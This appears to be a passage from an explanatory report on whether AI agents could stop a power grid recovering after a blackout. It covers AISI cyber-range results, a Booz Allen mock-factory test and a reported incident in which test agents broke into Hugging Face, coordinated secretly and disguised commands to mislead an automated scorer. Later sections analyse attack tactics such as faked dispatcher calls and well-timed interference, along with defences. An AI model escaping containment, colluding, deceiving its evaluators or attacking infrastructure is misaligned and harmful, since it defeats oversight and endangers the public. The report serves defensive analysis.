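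The model also allows only one attack. *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) includes the state of the grid at different stages of repair, so its method can account for damage that takes a long time to fix. The attacker still does not attack again during the repairs.

Both studies use a simplified power flow calculation that omits reactive power, so neither could reproduce a voltage collapse like the one in Iberia. Their models are better suited to deciding which lines to harden or where to keep spare transformers than to predicting whether a restart would succeed.

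### What AI systems have done in tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeover of one of its ranges, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the range, a corporate network called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

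The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. In both ranges the model started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it.

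On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy. Despite its name, this range contains no power equipment. It simulates a fictional company's office and research network, with strong security controls and no planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

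The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more. But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and the range had automatic protection but no security staff to respond. A faulty router setting also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

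Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular, an outside company, had earlier given the model 52% for evasion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a smaller improvement than in its other skills. Evasion would matter a great deal to an attacker trying to stay in a utility's network throughout a restart.

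The consulting company Booz Allen ran the test closest to a real industrial site and published its results in October 2026. It built an isolated mock factory with real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. AI models achieved all eight attack goals it set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone containing the industrial controls.

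The models could change what operators saw on their screens. They also found one SCADA gateway with live connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller they had identified. A shared dependency like this would let an attacker defeat several recovery paths at once.

Some defences worked, but the models often found another route when something blocked them. On one run, a local setting stopped a model from starting the motor remotely, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. The models had help and restrictions that a real attacker would not have. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that operators gave them general directions and had to approve each use of a vulnerability and each physical action. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

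### Attacks by AI agents outside the tests

AI agents have also attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. Investigators estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*.

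More than 1,200 of the agents organised themselves on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages. Some persuaded others to end their own runs to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed, agents disguised the commands they were running to mislead an automated scoring program rather than a person.

The incident is evidence that many agents can coordinate an attack and conceal some of their actions. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop a grid from recovering, because they attacked an online platform, apparently to do well in their evaluation, and no one was trying to restart anything during the attack.

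OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. A developer that discovers its own AI attacking a power grid could switch the AI off, but if the discovery came that late, substation batteries that last eight hours would have run out days earlier. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that later solved Zero Energy, took no part.

Later that month, agents in AISI's own tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. The tests had open internet access, which made such actions easier.

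### How far this is from defeating a grid's recovery

To stop a grid from recovering, an AI would have to get into the control networks of many companies, stay in them while people searched for it, and understand different kinds of equipment. It would then have to keep interfering long enough to drain batteries or damage equipment, even after crews had switched to manual control. None of these tests combined those tasks.

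Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos gave AI models the information they needed about simulated water and power systems, then asked for plans to attack them. The three best models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, but some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker would not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

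In an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations, an attacker's AI tools identified a water system's management interface as a possible way into the industrial controls. Help Net Security reports that investigators found no evidence the attacker reached the controls. It also describes recent attacks that caused floods at American water utilities and shut a British gas-fired plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed these to AI.

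A rough calculation shows why it matters that AISI's ranges had no human defenders. Suppose an AI succeeds in 30% of attempts, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, and has to take control of ten sites. Its chance of taking all ten is about 1 in 170,000 with one attempt at each site, and about 75% with ten attempts at each. At $168 an attempt, the cost of a typical Zero Energy run, the 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000.

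If defenders notice one failed attempt in five and then permanently shut the AI out of that site, the chance that it takes all ten sites falls from 75% to about 2%. This calculation assumes the sites are independent. The risk is higher if they all use the same equipment, but it may be lower because an alarm at one site would probably alert the other nine.

It is also unclear who would attempt such an attack. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) says that attackers could cause blackouts longer than any the United States had experienced, but notes considerable debate about how serious the threat was. AI reduces the skill and labour an attack like this needs, but that does not show whether anyone has a reason to carry one out.

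The gap has been narrowing quickly. In April 2026 no model had completed Cooling Tower, but by December two had broken into a hardened network without help. A utility that replaces its control systems every 15 or 20 years can't base its plans only on what AI can do now.

### How an AI could obstruct a restart

An AI's main advantage over a human attacker would be the number of places where it could act at once. The 2015 attack that cut power at three Ukrainian power companies needed about 20 people. With as many agents as joined the Hugging Face attack, an AI could assign 14 to each of 50 substations. A utility can't multiply its crews in the same way, and its crews have to drive to each substation.

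The AI could also study the restoration plan. Grid operators, distributors and power stations all need copies, so the AI may only need to break into the least protected company. An AI that reads several companies' plans together might notice a substation or fuel supplier that they all depend on. The companies may have missed this because each wrote its own plan.

Restoration without SCADA relies heavily on the telephone, and software can now imitate a person's voice from a recording. An adversary could call a crew in the dispatcher's voice and send them to the wrong substation or, worse, tell them to connect a block of customers before the generator is ready.

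A utility can guard against false calls by having crews ring back on a known number or use code words agreed in person, but these checks take time. In the earlier example of 30 substations reporting by telephone, if checking added thirty seconds to each call, the control room would need five people to answer instead of four.

An AI could do more harm by waiting than by attacking at once. Suppose operators need three hours to build a stable island and the substation batteries last eight hours. If the AI interrupts each attempt after ten minutes, the operators lose little time and can keep trying. If it waits until each attempt is almost complete, two failures use up nearly six hours and leave too little time for a third attempt.

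But waiting also gives defenders time to find the AI. An AI that stays quiet for three hours is harder to notice, but it may lose its access if defenders clear malware from each substation before connecting it, as they did on Plum Island.

### What would limit it

An AI adversary can adapt only if it can observe the grid and send commands. A large AI model normally runs in a data centre, so disconnecting a control network from all outside networks also cuts off the AI. The AI could leave behind malware with fixed instructions, as the attackers did in Kyiv in 2016, but the malware could not adapt when crews did something unexpected. After isolation, crews would therefore face something more like a difficult equipment fault than an adaptive adversary.

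This protection depends on how complete the isolation is. Operators need some links to restart a grid, and each one they reopen to speed up the work could let the AI back in. A smaller AI might also run on a computer inside the utility's network. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model that capable needs powerful hardware, which a typical substation doesn't have but a utility's own data centre might.

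Protection relays still work on an isolated site. An old electromechanical relay has no software for an AI to change, but crews would have to test a digital one before they trusted it.

Defenders can use AI too, and they can start before an attack. AISI reported that when it used AI models to search its own live systems, several found previously unknown critical flaws, which its engineers fixed. In a British government pilot, departments checked the flaws that AI tools had found and fixed all the critical ones, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. Defenders also have the advantage of knowing their own network and being allowed to inspect all of it.

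Making the repairs is the difficult part. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. An office computer can restart overnight, but a utility may have to take a power station or substation out of service to update its controls, and it may want to test the update first. If an AI finds 60 flaws in a week and engineers can fix 10, the backlog grows by 50 a week, and an attacker with a similar AI needs only one flaw that is still open.

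People on site remain the best protection, because no AI has yet been able to drive to a substation and turn a switch. Where equipment has a true manual control, the AI's speed gives it no advantage over a slow technician.

### Trading halts

Trading halts are designed on the assumption that buyers will return if they have time to think. That is reasonable after a panic, but an adversary might keep spreading false information during the pause, or interfere with the firms that do most of the buying when trading resumes. American exchanges would reopen after 15 minutes even if the adversary were still active.

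Because the rules are public, an adversary can choose when to try to trigger a halt. Pushing the whole market down by 7% would be extremely expensive, but on a day when it had already fallen 6%, a further 1.1% drop would be enough. Traders selling in anticipation of the halt, as they may have done in China, could cause part of that drop.

The harm would be limited, however, because each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, brokers can trace orders to an account and disconnect it, and exchanges can cancel trades afterwards. An adversary could disrupt trading for an afternoon this way, but to stop a market from recovering for days it would probably have to attack the computers that match and record trades, which a price-based halt does not protect.

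### Islanding

Islanding relies on the trouble being on the other side of the boundary. If the adversary already has access to computers in every island, disconnecting the power lines between them does not remove that access.

A small island is also easier to destabilize. After a sudden 20 MW increase in demand, the frequency of the 100 MVA hydro unit from the earlier example would start to fall at 1.67 Hz per second. On a 30,000 MVA grid with the same inertia constant, the initial rate would be less than 0.006 Hz per second. An adversary that can switch 20 MW of demand might therefore black out the island, even though it would barely affect the large grid.

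Islands help more if they have different equipment. Suppose an adversary has a 30% chance of being able to bring down each of four islands. If the islands' weaknesses are independent, the chance that it can bring down all four is less than 1%. If they all use the same controller with the same flaw, that chance could be as high as 30%. Operators therefore have to cut the data links between islands as well as the power lines, and should avoid using one supplier for all of them.

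### Black start

A black start depends on a few particular generators working and on nobody disturbing the first island while it grows. It is probably the most exposed of the four safeguards. South Australia had contracts with only two restart stations in 2016, and an adversary may learn from a written plan exactly which stations matter.

Secrecy can help. Brown and colleagues modelled patrols on part of the Arizona-Mexico border. The best plan detected 11% of crossings when infiltrators could see the checkpoints and sensors. Hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks raised this to 60%, although infiltrators would eventually learn to avoid them.

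Grid operators rarely use a restart plan, so an adversary has few chances to learn from experience. A utility with three workable restart paths could choose one at random on the day, and an adversary that had prepared to block only one path would have a one-in-three chance of blocking the right one. This works only if staff have practised all three paths, because an untested switching sequence can fail without any adversary, as one did at Quarantine Power Station. An adversary that can watch the restart will also soon see which path the operators have chosen.

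Where operators can restart from a neighbouring grid, as Spain did, an adversary would also have to black out the neighbour or keep the connecting lines disconnected.

### Hand switching

Hand switching works only if the controls are independent of the network, crews can reach them, and the instructions crews receive are genuine. The first condition is the easiest to check in advance. A technician can disconnect a breaker's communications, operate it by hand and confirm that it does not respond to remote commands.

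Once a breaker is in local mode, an adversary has to manipulate the crews instead, for example by sending them to the wrong place or misleading them about which equipment is live. Crews can resist this by measuring the voltage themselves and refusing any instruction they can't confirm. A switching sequence kept on paper at each substation would also let them keep working for some time if they lost contact with the control room.

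Hand switching is hardest for an AI to defeat in a regional blackout like Ukraine's in 2015, when the lines feeding the substations stay live. In a national blackout, crews have to coordinate with the power stations as they reconnect each block of customers. They would need communications they can trust, which an adversary would have good reason to attack first.
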